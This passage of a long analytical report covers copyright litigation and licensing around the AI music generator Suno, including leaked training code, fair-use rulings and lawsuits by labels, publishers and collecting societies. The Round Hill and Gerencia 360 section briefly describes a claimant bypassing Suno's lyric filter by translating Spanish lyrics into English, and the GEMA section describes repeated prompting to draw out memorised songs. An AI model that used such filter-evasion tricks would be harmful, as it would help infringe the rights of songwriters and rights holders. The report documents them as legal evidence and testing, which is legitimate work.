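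A copyright misuse defence seems unlikely to succeed. The appeals court for Massachusetts does not appear to have adopted it, and copyright owners are generally free to refuse a licence. Universal's 2025 licensing deal with Udio also makes it harder to argue that Universal wants to keep AI out of music entirely. Suno would have a stronger case if it could show that the labels had used their catalogues to make streaming services restrict AI songs that copy nothing from those catalogues, because the labels would then be trying to control music they don't own.

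### The attempt to question Apple

Suno hopes to get such evidence from Apple, which runs the streaming service Apple Music and is not a party to the case. It sent Apple a subpoena, a legal demand that in this case would require the company to answer questions under oath. Apple asked a federal court in California to cancel it, and Suno opposed that on 27 October. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026) lists the four subjects Suno still wants to ask about:

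- Apple's current licensing negotiations with Universal and Sony
- whether Apple has assessed running Apple Music without either company's catalogue
- streaming fraud on Apple Music
- what Apple and the labels or the RIAA have told each other about Suno

The most revealing question is whether Apple could operate without a label's catalogue. If Apple has concluded that it couldn't operate without Universal's, that would help show how much pressure Universal can apply in negotiations. Suno says the labels have used their catalogues to win anti-AI terms from streaming services, and that only Apple can provide information on these points.

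Streaming fraud is relevant to the labels' claim of market harm, which is that songs made with Suno take streaming royalties that would otherwise go to their artists. On Deezer, AI songs get only a tiny share of plays, and many of those plays are fraudulent. If Apple's figures are similar, Suno can argue that very few people are choosing its songs over the labels'. The labels can answer that fake plays also take money from the royalty pool. Suno would presumably blame the fraudsters, who could run the same scheme with human-made songs, though AI makes it much cheaper to produce the thousands of tracks they need.

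Apple has its own reasons to resist, since its negotiations with the labels are commercially sensitive. Suno says the court's existing confidentiality order is enough protection. Magistrate Judge DeMarchi was due to hear the dispute on 1 December. She had found earlier in 2026 that YouTube's cipher counts as an access control.

### Is AI training fair use?

US courts have not settled this, and none appears to have ruled yet on a music generator. Suno relies on two rulings from June 2025 in which federal judges in San Francisco found that training language models on books was fair use. Judge Alsup ruled for Anthropic on its training, which he called "quintessentially transformative" (Fortune, 2026), and compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

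The two judges disagreed about competition, which is the most important issue for Suno. The authors had argued that AI models would produce floods of competing books. Alsup thought this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more competing authors. Chhabria thought such a flood could defeat fair use, and in many cases would. Meta won in his case because the authors had brought almost no evidence of a flood. Chhabria listed songs among the works that generative AI could flood the market with.

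Universal and Sony need Saylor to take Chhabria's view, and they have a stronger case under it than the writers who sued in his court did. Suno makes only audio, its paying users may sell the songs, and some of those songs have had millions of streams. The labels also cite the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, which said that a commercial use is less likely to be fair if it has much the same purpose as the original. A Suno song serves the same purpose as a Universal song far more obviously than a chatbot's answer serves the purpose of a novel.

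Suno's best reply is that copyright in a recording has never protected its owner against imitations. A human band may legally record a soundalike that competes with the original, so Suno can argue that copyright law doesn't recognise competition from its own soundalikes as a harm. Chhabria's reasoning contradicts this argument, because the harm he had in mind comes from works that don't infringe. Suno's objection is stronger for sound recordings than for books, since Congress expressly allowed soundalikes. But a human band doesn't have to copy millions of recordings first, and it can't make thousands of songs a day.

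The labels also say Suno's copying deprives them of licence fees for AI training. Both San Francisco judges rejected this argument for books. Chhabria thought it was circular, because a copyright owner loses a fee only if the law required one. The labels can now point to an actual market, since Warner has granted Suno a licence. They sought documents about how that deal would change Suno's business, but Levenson refused in April, writing that settlements are weak evidence of what a market is like. The labels objected that the agreement was also a commercial arrangement for the future. Their objection is reasonable, but a company facing billions in possible damages may well pay more than a willing buyer would.

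A September 2026 ruling gives the labels some encouragement. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival research service. Suno also competes with the owners of the works it copied. However, ROSS's tool searched for existing court decisions rather than generating new works, and the court distinguished it from generative AI, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). None of these rulings binds Saylor.

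### Does it matter where the copies came from?

Anthropic had bought and scanned some books and downloaded millions of others from pirate libraries. Judge Alsup ruled that training was fair use, but that keeping the pirated books in a permanent library was not. Facing a trial over the pirated copies, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Weeks later, the labels asked to add their stream-ripping claim against Suno. Sony has since joined Warner in suing Anthropic over songs, in a complaint that calls the settlement "just the cost of doing business."

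Meta had also used pirate libraries, but Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they were for and found that the piracy didn't change the result. If Saylor follows Chhabria, how Suno obtained the recordings will matter mainly to the circumvention claim. If Saylor follows Alsup, Suno could win on training and still lose on some of the copies it made beforehand.

Suno's position is better than Anthropic's in one way, because the labels themselves put many of their recordings on YouTube for anyone to play, while Anthropic took books from pirate libraries that had no right to offer them. But Suno had no permission to save the recordings, and like Anthropic it took copies without paying.

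Alsup's other concern was that Anthropic kept books whether or not it trained on them. The labels' amended complaint similarly alleges that only "a portion of this vast collection" became training material. The leaked code supports this a little, since it contains a note about filtering out non-music. Suno can defend the recordings it used for training by pointing to the new product it made, but it would have a harder time defending recordings it downloaded, stored and never used. The labels may already know from discovery how many of those there are.

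The schedule puts a decision on fair use well into 2027. Discovery in the first suit was due to close on 30 September 2026, and the two sides have until 9 April 2027 to ask Saylor to rule without a trial. Suno could still settle with Universal and Sony before then, as it did with Warner, but their licensing talks had reportedly stalled by May 2026.

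## Why did Warner, BMG and Believe license music to Suno?

Warner, BMG and Believe say they licensed music to Suno so that their artists could earn money from AI songs and control how Suno uses their work. Warner also got Suno to promise to retire its older models, a concession that might have taken years to win in court. The leak doesn't seem to have prompted any of the deals. Warner signed almost eight months before the leak became public, and Suno had been promising a licensed model for 2026 ever since.

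### The Warner settlement

Suno announced the Warner deal on 25 November 2025, by coincidence the same day the hacker got in. Warner dropped its claims, and Suno bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner. The companies kept the financial terms secret. Ten months later, Schwarzkopp (2026) wrote in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* that nobody outside the deal knew what was in it.

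In *A new chapter in music creation*, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, described the public part of the deal with Warner. Warner artists could opt in to letting people use their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI-generated songs, and would earn money if they did. Suno would build new models from licensed music, stop free users from downloading their songs, and limit downloads for paying users.

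Warner does not appear to have commented on the leak. Its chief executive, Robert Kyncl, sent staff a note about Suno in September 2026, but Axios' report on the note, *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), does not mention the leak. Kyncl may have discussed the leak elsewhere, for example with investors.

Warner would have learned little from the leak about Suno's use of YouTube, because Suno told the labels in May 2025, while Warner was still suing it, that it had downloaded audio from the site. Warner settled three weeks after the labels' experts began searching Suno's training data and seven weeks before they had final results, so it gave up its claims without a full count of its recordings in the data.

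### BMG and Believe

BMG, owned by the German media group Bertelsmann, represents more than three million songs and recordings. Believe, a Paris company, distributes music for independent artists and labels. It owns TuneCore, which musicians without a label use to put their songs on streaming services.

| | Warner | BMG | Believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 25 November 2025 | 12 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
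| Music for training | Recordings that Warner selected | Recordings and compositions | Music from participating artists and labels |
| Past use of its music | Settled, with the lawsuit | Settled | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Other terms | Suno bought Songkick | Joint development of new products | Believe will distribute songs made with the new model |

Believe had been one of Suno's harshest critics. On 30 April it began blocking songs made with Suno and other unlicensed generators, which it called "pirate studios". Its chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said that songs from those companies' existing models were illegal and would stay so "for the foreseeable future", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). He objected to models the companies had already trained, so he could accept songs from a new one without contradicting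 himself. But Believe now relies on Suno's account of how it made that model.

Believe (2026) attributed its change of policy to "the progress achieved in recent months for artists", and mentioned Suno's new download limits. Since 3 September, Suno has let subscribers who can make 500 songs a month download only 20 of them, and those who can make 2,000 download only 60. This makes it harder to flood streaming services with Suno songs, but Suno set no limit for people using Suno Studio, its production software.

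### Payment and control

Kyncl told Warner's staff that its artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers. He described this as a new kind of income, from people making music rather than listening to it, and expected it to grow as Spotify, Udio and others launched similar products. He called licensing the "most effective lever" for protecting artists, but still saw a need for legislation and lawsuits like Warner's against Anthropic.

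Suno's payments to its partners are probably small so far. Its subscriptions were bringing in just over $300 million a year in February 2026, and neither side has disclosed what share goes to the partners. Each 10% of that revenue would give them about $30 million a year combined, or roughly half a percent of Warner's annual revenue. If Suno paid out two-thirds, about what streaming services pay, the total would be about $200 million a year.

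It is also unclear how much of this money artists will get. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* objected that labels get paid from launch while artists have to wait for "a product that does not exist yet", a set of opt-in tools for remixing an artist's songs or building new ones around their sound. This is a little harsh on Warner, given Kyncl's promise about subscription revenue, but he doesn't seem to have explained how Warner will divide that revenue. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, has said that this is up to the rights holders. They can't simply copy how streaming royalties work, because streaming services count plays, and there is no comparable count of how much each training recording contributed to a generated song.

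BMG and Believe put more emphasis on choice. BMG executive Celine Joshua said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG* that "choice is the guiding principle." Some artists want to take part. Singer-songwriter Ali Gatie uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos and is already letting fans remix his songs on it.

But agreeing to a remix tool is different from agreeing to training. Warner's published opt-in terms cover only the use of names, voices and compositions in new songs, and don't mention training a model on recordings. Brody said that Warner had "basically figured out which music to hand over" for training. The new model may therefore have been trained on some Warner artists' recordings without their individual agreement, although Warner could have asked them privately, and some of their contracts may require it to.

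BMG's artists may have more say. Schmahl, writing for the music technology site Gearnews, reported that BMG's opt-in covers training as well as generated songs. BMG also settled with Suno over its past use of BMG's music, but it is unclear whether artists who don't opt in will get any of the settlement money. Believe's deal covers music from participating "artists and labels", so a small label may be able to agree on behalf of its artists.

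Universal prefers a different kind of control, a "walled garden" where fans can remix songs but can't take the results elsewhere. Udio won Universal over by agreeing to replace its general song generator with such a service, whereas Suno is offering remixes alongside its generator. Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026) suggested that Universal is still suing because of this difference. If so, an agreement about training data alone would not satisfy Universal.

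### What Suno trained v6 on

Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026, eight weeks after 404 Media's report. Subscribers can use v6 and the less predictable v6-wild, and v6-mini is open to everyone. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), Brody said that Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its predecessors, with nothing from Universal or Sony. He listed its sources as licensed music, user data and what Suno's team had learned from earlier work.

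At launch, the licensed music seems to have been mostly or entirely Warner's. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) described the training data as Warner music and user data, and reported that Suno was only then adding music from BMG and Believe.

Even if Suno used only Warner's recordings, it might still have needed permission from others. A Warner artist may record a song written or co-written by someone signed to Universal's or Sony's publishing company. Warner can license the recording but not the other company's share of the composition. Suno's statement that v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony leaves unclear whether Suno excluded such songs.

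Suno has also described the user data in different ways. The company told Music Business Worldwide that it meant preference data, not audio that users had uploaded. Suno records signals about which of the two versions of each song the user prefers. But according to Schwarzkopp, Shulman said on a Billboard podcast that v6 also builds on the outputs of earlier versions of the model. After Universal and Sony sued over v6, Suno listed its users' "creations" as well as their preferences.

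Suno's terms of service allow it to train on users' songs, and its California disclosure about training data suggests that it does. If the disclosure describes v6, a large share of the more than 100 million music files it reports are probably songs that people made with older models, because no label's catalogue is close to that size.

Suno said it would retire the older models as v6 rolled out. Retiring a model ends customers' access to it but doesn't necessarily delete it or the recordings used to train it. Suno probably can't delete that material yet, because companies have to preserve evidence during a lawsuit.

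### How v6 could inherit from older models

The most direct way to build a new model on an old one is to copy the old model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and continue training from there. If Suno really trained v6 from scratch, it didn't do this.

A new model can also learn from an old model's output. Suppose an older Suno model learned from thousands of soul recordings how to arrange horns behind a singer. Its soul songs would have similar arrangements, and v6 could learn the pattern from those songs without any of the original recordings. General style would pass on more easily than a particular melody, because the old model would have to reproduce the melody often enough for v6 to learn it.

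Universal and Sony allege that Suno used knowledge distillation for v6, which means training a model to reproduce what another model has learned. This would be one way for v6 to benefit from the labels' recordings.

If Suno used only preferences, much less would carry over from the old model to v6. Each choice between two songs is at most one bit of information, so 100 million choices would take up about as much space as four songs stored as MP3s. But the choices are useless without the songs they refer to, so it matters how Suno used them. It could have trained v6 directly on both songs to favour the one the user liked, which is close to training on the old model's output. Or it could have trained a separate program to predict what people like, and used it to score v6's songs. Then v6 would learn listeners' tastes without training on the old songs.

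Suno's own statements, which make up most of the public evidence, show that it carried something over from the older models, but not how much or whether doing so amounts to distillation. Brody said that much of what makes a model better is "actually not the data it is trained on" but research, design and tuning. That is plausible, but the tuning relies on the preferences of people who were using the older models.

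Outsiders could test whether v6 learned indirectly from Universal or Sony recordings by giving it prompts like those the labels used in 2024, when an older model reproduced a producer's audio signature. If v6 reproduced a signature found only on those companies' recordings, that would be strong evidence that it had. A negative result would be less informative, because v6 could have inherited a general style without any recognisable details. Suno's training records would be better evidence, and the labels can ask for them in their September lawsuit.

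### What the deals mean in court

Universal and Sony cite all three deals in their September complaint as evidence of a market for AI training licences. Sony makes a related argument against Udio, saying the company's "belated embrace of licensing" underscores that its earlier copying was unlawful.

Believe's deal is probably better evidence of a market for training licenses than Warner's, which settled a lawsuit. Believe does not appear to have sued Suno, so its deal looks more like an ordinary sale. But Believe also agreed to resume distributing songs made by Suno's users, so it is hard to tell how much of the price was for training.

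Brody has said that a deal about data is "the wrong way to think about this partnership". That sounds like marketing, but it could also help Suno's lawyers. If Suno is mainly paying for new products and access to artists, the deals are weaker evidence of what a training licence is worth. But Brody also said that Suno had licensed data "to train on", and the labels will surely quote that.

Paying for licences does not mean admitting that the earlier copying was illegal. The rap group 2 Live Crew released a parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" after asking for permission and being refused. In 1994 the US Supreme Court held that the request did not count against the group's fair use defence, since the group might only have wanted to avoid a lawsuit. Suno can likewise argue that it bought licences only to avoid lawsuits.

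Suno calls v6 its best model yet, which complicates the case for both sides. If Suno could build v6 without Universal's and Sony's recordings, it is harder for Suno to argue that it needed to copy them for earlier models. Suno could reply that the recordings can't have been worth much if v6 is better without them. The labels' inheritance argument is partly an answer to this, because it would explain how v6 could still benefit from recordings that were not in its training data.

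### Did the leak lead to the deals?

Suno would almost certainly have released a licensed model in 2026 without the leak. It had promised one in November 2025, and when it announced its new funding in June 2026, it said the model would arrive "in the coming months", according to Jack Righteous' *Suno licensed model era*, a blog post for AI musicians. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* mentioned the leak and suggested it was no accident that Suno was retiring its older models. The older models' unlicensed training data was surely a reason, but Suno had agreed to retire them long before the public saw the code.

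BMG and Suno probably began negotiating before July, since they would have needed time to agree on a worldwide deal covering both recordings and compositions. The timing is still more suggestive of a link to the leak, because they announced the deal four weeks after it. But Suno also lost to GEMA in Munich on 31 July, which seems more likely than the leak to have put pressure on its negotiations with German-owned BMG. Neither Suno's announcement, *Announcing a Landmark Global Partnership with BMG* (Shulman, 2026), nor BMG's quoted statements mention the leak.

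The leak could still have affected the price. BMG was not part of the major labels' lawsuit and had no access to their evidence, so it may have learned more from the leaked code than Warner did. A list of Suno's sources, even without song titles, would have been useful in negotiating payment for past use.

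## How did publishers, collecting societies and music libraries respond?

Publishers, collecting societies, a music library and the owners of Elvis Presley's rights have brought at least nine cases against Suno since January 2025, but only three rely on the leaked code. Richard Busch of Adams & Reese filed all three. Another three cases began before the leak. The rest are mainly about songs that Suno's models produced, which people can hear without seeing the company's files.

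The table below covers eight of the cases. It leaves out one in Copenhagen, which the Danish collecting society Koda began in November 2025.

| Claimant | Filed | Court | Works | Maximum from Suno | Uses the leaked code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA | 21 January 2025 | Munich Regional Court | 6 songs | Damages not yet set | No, filed earlier |
| Jamendo | 29 June 2026 (dropped 13 August) | Federal court, Massachusetts | About 55,600 tracks | Unclear | No, filed earlier |
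| Round Hill | 17 August 2026 | Federal court, Northern California | 500 compositions so far | $75 million for infringement, perhaps $1 billion later | Yes |
| Gerencia 360 | 31 August 2026 | Federal court, Northern California | 444 works for infringement, 1,174 for other claims | $98.9 million | Yes |
| Reservoir | 21 October 2026 | Federal court, Northern California | 1,050 compositions | $186.4 million | Yes |
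| SOCAN | 2 September 2026 | Canada | 150 sample outputs | Unclear | Apparently not |
| Presley's rights holders | 6 November 2026 | California | Presley's voice, likeness and copyrighted material | Unclear | Apparently not |
| Eminem's publisher | Early November 2026 | United States | Eminem's lyrics | Unclear | Apparently not |

### Round Hill and Gerencia 360

Round Hill Music, whose catalogue includes "Iris" by the Goo Goo Dolls and James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)", was the first of these claimants to use the leaked code in court. It sued less than five weeks after 404 Media's report. Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece* reports that the company does not intend to settle. Round Hill listed 500 compositions and plans to add "potentially ten thousand or more" works. At $150,000 in damages each, 10,000 works would come to $1.5 billion.

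Round Hill used the code to find the size of the youtube_music dataset and to identify a second defendant, Bright Data. It accused Bright Data of contributory infringement (helping someone else to infringe) and sought $75 million from it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill's Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. Gerencia 360 Music, a Californian label and publisher of regional Mexican music, sued Suno and Bright Data two weeks later through the same lawyers. Bright Data told Music Business Worldwide that it gives access to publicly available information, and that such access is "legally recognized and well established".

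Some of these allegations go beyond the leaked material. Gerencia 360 Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) cites 404 Media for the claim that Suno used Bright Data's proxies to scrape YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius, but the reported code links the proxies only to YouTube. Gerencia 360 also says public sources confirm that Suno took songs from Spotify, SoundCloud and Tidal, but none of those services is on the leaked list.

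Both companies alleged that what Bright Data sold Suno was "only good for copyright infringement". They had reason to claim it had no other use, because in 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that Sony was not liable for what people taped on its video recorders, since the machines had substantial lawful uses. Proxies also have plenty of lawful uses, and Gerencia 360 itself cites two cases that Bright Data won over the scraping of public posts.

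On 19 October, Round Hill and Gerencia 360 dropped Bright Data from their suits. They gave no reason and didn't mention a settlement, and they can sue Bright Data again, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026). Two days later Busch filed Reservoir's suit, which describes Bright Data's tools at length but names only Suno as a defendant. He had probably decided that Bright Data wasn't worth pursuing for now. Gerencia 360's claims had totaled $165.5 million because they counted the same 444 works once against each company. Without Bright Data, they total $98.9 million.

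The leak also helped Round Hill explain why it hadn't sued earlier, since probably nobody outside the two companies knew about Bright Data's role before July. That explanation matters less for the claims against Suno, because Round Hill sued within three years of Suno's August 2024 admission about its training data.

Gerencia 360 also tested Suno's filters. Suno refused to make a norteño song from the Spanish lyrics of "15 Besos", by Cornelio Vega y su Dinastía, but accepted an English translation of them and titled the result "Quince Besos". This is good evidence that people can get round the filter. The title is only weak evidence that Suno trained on the song, because a model could translate "fifteen kisses" back into Spanish even if the original wasn't in its training data.

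### Reservoir v. Suno

The music publisher Reservoir sued Suno on 21 October over 1,050 compositions, including Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now", Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" and Madonna's "Papa Don't Preach". It filed a separate suit against Anthropic the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). Reservoir chose compositions whose US rights it wholly owns or exclusively controls, and says it has registered every one. That should help it avoid some of the ownership arguments that Universal and Sony face over their 60,202 recordings.

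Reservoir can't yet prove that Suno copied these songs. The labels have audio fingerprints, whereas Reservoir argues from Suno's own description of its training data that copying is "a near certainty". That inference is strong for a publisher, because Reservoir only has to show that Suno copied some recording of the song, by anyone, while a label has to show that Suno copied its particular recording. Hundreds of singers have recorded "Both Sides Now", so a company that collected tens of millions of recordings very likely collected at least one of them.

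It relies on 404 Media's report for the claim that Suno scraped "millions of songs and lyrics" through Bright Data's proxies. It also says that one of Suno's programs for YouTube Music saved 2,057,486 artist records, which are presumably entries about artists, such as names and page addresses, not songs. That is slightly more than the 2,013,545 clips in the youtube_music file, so Suno may have listed artists first and then looked for their music.

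The artist records could help with Reservoir's claim that Suno removed copyright management information, such as a work's title, author and owner. Suno says its training metadata excludes artists' names, so if it collected them along with the music, it must have left them out later. But Reservoir has to show that Suno removed the information intentionally, and knew or should have known that this would help hide infringement. Suno can answer that it left names out to stop people from imitating particular artists. Reservoir also needs information about its songwriters, who are often not the performers.

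Reservoir's account of logins and paywalls is weaker. It says its songs are on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Amazon Music, SoundCloud and Tidal, and that all six require an account, a subscription or some other credentials. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Reservoir sues Suno for $157.5m over 1,050 songs in AI training data* that Reservoir quotes Suno's assurance about respecting paywalls while alleging the opposite. The allegation doesn't fit YouTube, the only one of the six on the leaked list, because anyone can play most songs there without an account.

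#### The damages

Reservoir makes three claims and asks for the maximum on each, counting one violation per song. The minimums in the table are the normal statutory ones.

| Claim | Range per song | Minimum for 1,050 songs | Maximum for 1,050 songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | $750 to $150,000 | $787,500 | $157.5 million |
| Getting round technical protection | $200 to $2,500 | $210,000 | $2.625 million |
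| Removing copyright information | $2,500 to $25,000 | $2.625 million | $26.25 million |
| Total | | $3.6 million | $186.4 million |

The infringement claim accounts for 85% of the maximum damages, so most of the money depends on fair use. A fair use win for Suno could also defeat the claim about removed information, since there might then be no infringement to hide. If both claims failed, Reservoir would be left with the circumvention claim, worth at most $2.6 million.

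#### "Infringe now", settle later

Reservoir says Suno's business model was to "infringe now", make billions by being first, and "try to settle on the cheap later". The claim matters partly because Reservoir can only get more than $30,000 a song if Suno infringed wilfully, as a company with that plan clearly would have. Without wilful infringement, the maximum for copying falls from $157.5 million to $31.5 million.

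The incentive Reservoir describes is real. If Suno settled at about $3,000 a work, the rate Anthropic paid authors, Reservoir's 1,050 songs would cost Suno $3.15 million, less than 1% of the $400 million or more it raised in June 2026. The order of events is also consistent with Reservoir's account, since Suno trained its early models before it signed its first major licence in late 2025.

However, the order of events would be the same if Suno had honestly believed it didn't need licences and had bought some later to end lawsuits. Reservoir is wrong to say that Suno "admittedly" had the plan. Suno has admitted to copying, but not to infringing. The closest thing to an admission is the early investor's remark about underwriting the risk of lawsuits, and he was speaking for the investors.

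Besides money, Reservoir wants a full account of Suno's training data and scraping, according to PayAuthors. It also wants the court to impound or destroy unauthorised copies of its songs, including any in "model weights". Round Hill made the same request. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy pirated files but not its models, so an order covering weights would be a much heavier penalty. Suno had not responded to Reservoir's suit when PayAuthors reported on it in October.

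### Can hacked code be used as evidence?

Reservoir, Round Hill and Gerencia 360 could probably use the leaked material as evidence, but with difficulty, and they have an easier way to get the same information. They don't need evidence yet, because a complaint only has to make plausible allegations, and lawyers may base those on press reports if they expect to find proof later. Gerencia 360's complaint cites 404 Media's article in its footnotes and makes most of its allegations about Suno "on information and belief", the usual phrase for things a plaintiff doesn't know first-hand.

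In the proposed class action by independent musicians, Suno argued that the musicians had to identify the particular Suno songs that infringed theirs. Judge Saylor still let most of their copyright claims go ahead in August, according to MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026). The musicians had sued in June 2025, so they had got that far without the leaked code.

At a trial, 404 Media's article probably couldn't prove what was in the code, because it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof that what it says is true. The reporter also relied on files from an anonymous hacker. The programmers' comments would have a better chance, because US rules let a party use statements that its opponent's employees made about their work. Somebody would still have to show that the files were genuine, and the hacker, ellie.191, is unlikely to testify. Suno's confirmation of the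 breach would help, though the company didn't confirm that particular files were genuine.

The theft is a separate problem. The rule against illegally obtained evidence mainly applies to the police. In a dispute between companies, judges often admit stolen material if the party using it had no part in the theft, and nobody has suggested that Busch or his clients were involved. But judges can exclude it if they think using it would be unfair. In 2016 a federal judge in Missouri stopped customers of the dating site Ashley Madison from using documents that hackers had stolen from its owner, even where journalists had already quoted them. Those documents included emails with the company's lawyers, which courts protect much more strongly than programmers' notes.

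Reservoir could more easily get the files by asking Suno for them. Once a case reaches discovery, it can demand the collection programs, the logs and any contract with Bright Data, and ask for datasets by name. If Suno hands over the originals, it no longer matters that a hacker once had copies. Because 404 Media has published the file names, Suno would also struggle to call the request vague. Suno's statement that the code is outdated wouldn't help, because the suits are about what it did in the years the code dates from.

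The three companies may not need the leaked files even for that when it comes to YouTube, because they can use Suno's admission about YT-DLP against Suno. The leak is more useful for demanding documents about the proxies, Deezer and Genius, which Suno's published admissions don't cover.

### GEMA v. Suno

GEMA won its case against Suno in Munich on 31 July 2026, sixteen days after 404 Media's report, but the leak did not affect the outcome. The German society had sued in January 2025, ten months before the hack. According to CMS, Suno's deadline for written arguments was 7 April 2026, more than three months before the public saw any of the code. GEMA didn't need the code because Suno agreed that it had trained on the songs.

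The case concerned the compositions of six songs, and not the recordings:

- "Atemlos durch die Nacht"
- "Big in Japan"
- "Daddy Cool"
- "Forever Young"
- "Rasputin"
- "Mambo No. 5" (the refrain only)

GEMA prompted versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model with each song's title, original lyrics and a musical style, without specifying any melody, harmony or rhythm. It repeated each prompt between four and 176 times and documented the outputs closest to the originals, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the judgment.

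The test shows that the model could produce a copy, but not how often an ordinary user would get one, because the results were the best of up to 176 attempts. The lyrics would have steered the model towards the right song, but GEMA hadn't supplied the tune, so that had to come from the model.

#### What the court decided

The judges found that Suno's model had memorised the songs, meaning it could reproduce them recognisably from simple prompts. Suno argued that its model holds only mathematical patterns, but the judges thought this made no difference, because under German law a copy can exist in a form that people can perceive only with the help of a device. Here the music generator was the device. The model was stored on servers in Germany, so the copies inside it infringed German copyright.

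Suno also blamed GEMA for the outputs, saying GEMA's prompts were complex and deliberately aimed at infringement. The court called them simple and open-ended, and held Suno responsible because it had designed the model and offered it to the public. It also rejected Suno's other defences. The judges reasoned that the EU's exception for data mining covers copies made for analysis, not copies that remain in a finished model. They added that Suno had not obtained the songs lawfully, because it had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher.

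Suno trained its model in the United States and argued that the German court therefore had no jurisdiction over the training. The court disagreed, applied US law, and found that all four fair use factors favoured the songwriters. It distinguished the case from the rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta because GEMA had presented Suno outputs that were substantially similar to the originals. Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, told DW that this focus on outputs connects the training to market harm (DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026)).

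US judges don't have to follow a Munich court on fair use. Its reasoning would also be of limited use to Universal and Sony, who are suing over how Suno trained its models, not over the songs it generates. The reasoning suits publishers such as Reservoir better because they own compositions, but they would need to find outputs that match those compositions as closely as the outputs in GEMA's case matched its songs.

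#### The orders and a possible appeal

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training, even in the United States, and to stop reproducing them in its models and offering them to users. Suno must also disclose the extent of its infringement and pay damages, which the court has yet to set. The ban on US training could be hard to enforce, since US courts rarely enforce foreign injunctions. Enforcement is easier in Germany, where courts can fine a company up to €250,000 for each breach of an injunction.

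Suno disagreed with the ruling and was still considering an appeal at the end of August. Parties in Germany normally have one month to appeal after receiving the full judgment, so Suno has probably had to decide by now. If it appealed, the ruling is not final. GEMA's similar victory over OpenAI in November 2025, which concerned song lyrics, is under appeal.

An order about six songs wouldn't change Suno's business much by itself. GEMA wants Suno to license its whole repertoire, and says in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that Suno ignored repeated requests to do so. GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, told DW that he didn't want to wipe Suno out, only to negotiate "on an eye-to-eye level". He wants each generated song to be priced high enough for human music to compete.

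Holzmüller supported this by saying that Suno's users make about seven million songs a day, and that about 75,000 of those reach streaming services. The second figure is probably too high. Deezer reported almost the same number in April, but for AI songs from every generator combined. Suno's own share must be smaller, unless many of its songs go to other services and never reach Deezer.

### SOCAN's 150 songs

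The Canadian society SOCAN sued Suno on 2 September 2026, seven weeks after the leak. Its evidence came from the public "Explore" page on Suno's website, so it didn't need the leaked code either. SOCAN searched the page and picked out 150 outputs that it says copy all or a substantial part of songs in its repertoire. SOCAN's page about the case, *L'innovation doit respecter la créativité humaine*, doesn't mention the leak. It lets visitors compare some of the outputs with the originals, including Avril Lavigne's "Sk8er Boi" and Tom Cochrane's "Life Is a Highway".

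GEMA made its own outputs, so the court knew exactly what inputs had produced them. SOCAN instead found songs that Suno's users had presumably made, perhaps by pasting in the lyrics. Suno also lets people upload audio and turn it into a new version, so some of the 150 songs could be copies of users' uploads, which would reveal little about Suno's training.

This may not hurt SOCAN much, because its case is mainly about performance rights. SOCAN says Suno infringes them by streaming the copies to people in Canada, which Suno does whether the melody came from its training data or from a user. Suno will probably answer that it only hosts what its users make. The Munich court rejected a similar defence under EU law because it found that Suno plays an active part in generating the songs, but a Canadian court would have to decide for itself.

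SOCAN wants damages and an order to stop the infringement. Like GEMA, it says it would welcome AI companies that get permission and pay.

### Jamendo's withdrawn suit

Jamendo is the only music library from the leaked list known to have sued Suno, and it has since dropped the case. The platform hosts more than 500,000 tracks by over 40,000 independent artists. Jamendo's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement, Violation of License Agreement, Breach of Contract* (2026) combined copyright claims with claims that Suno had broken a licence, which was possible because the 55,600 or so tracks came with their own licence.

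Jamendo sued Suno on 29 June, before the leak, so the suit can't have relied on it. A dataset named "jamendo" in the leaked code later seemed to support Jamendo's case. Yet on 13 August, four weeks after the leak, Jamendo withdrew the whole suit. Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement lawsuit against Suno* reported that the withdrawal was "without prejudice", which means Jamendo can sue again.

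Jamendo may have been negotiating with Suno, or it may have wanted to rewrite its complaint. It did something similar in its suit against Nvidia over the same kind of collection, dropping the case on 9 October and refiling it three days later, according to PayAuthors' *Jamendo refiles its copyright suit against NVIDIA* (2026). A new complaint against Suno could cite the leaked dataset.

### Presley's voice and Eminem's lyrics

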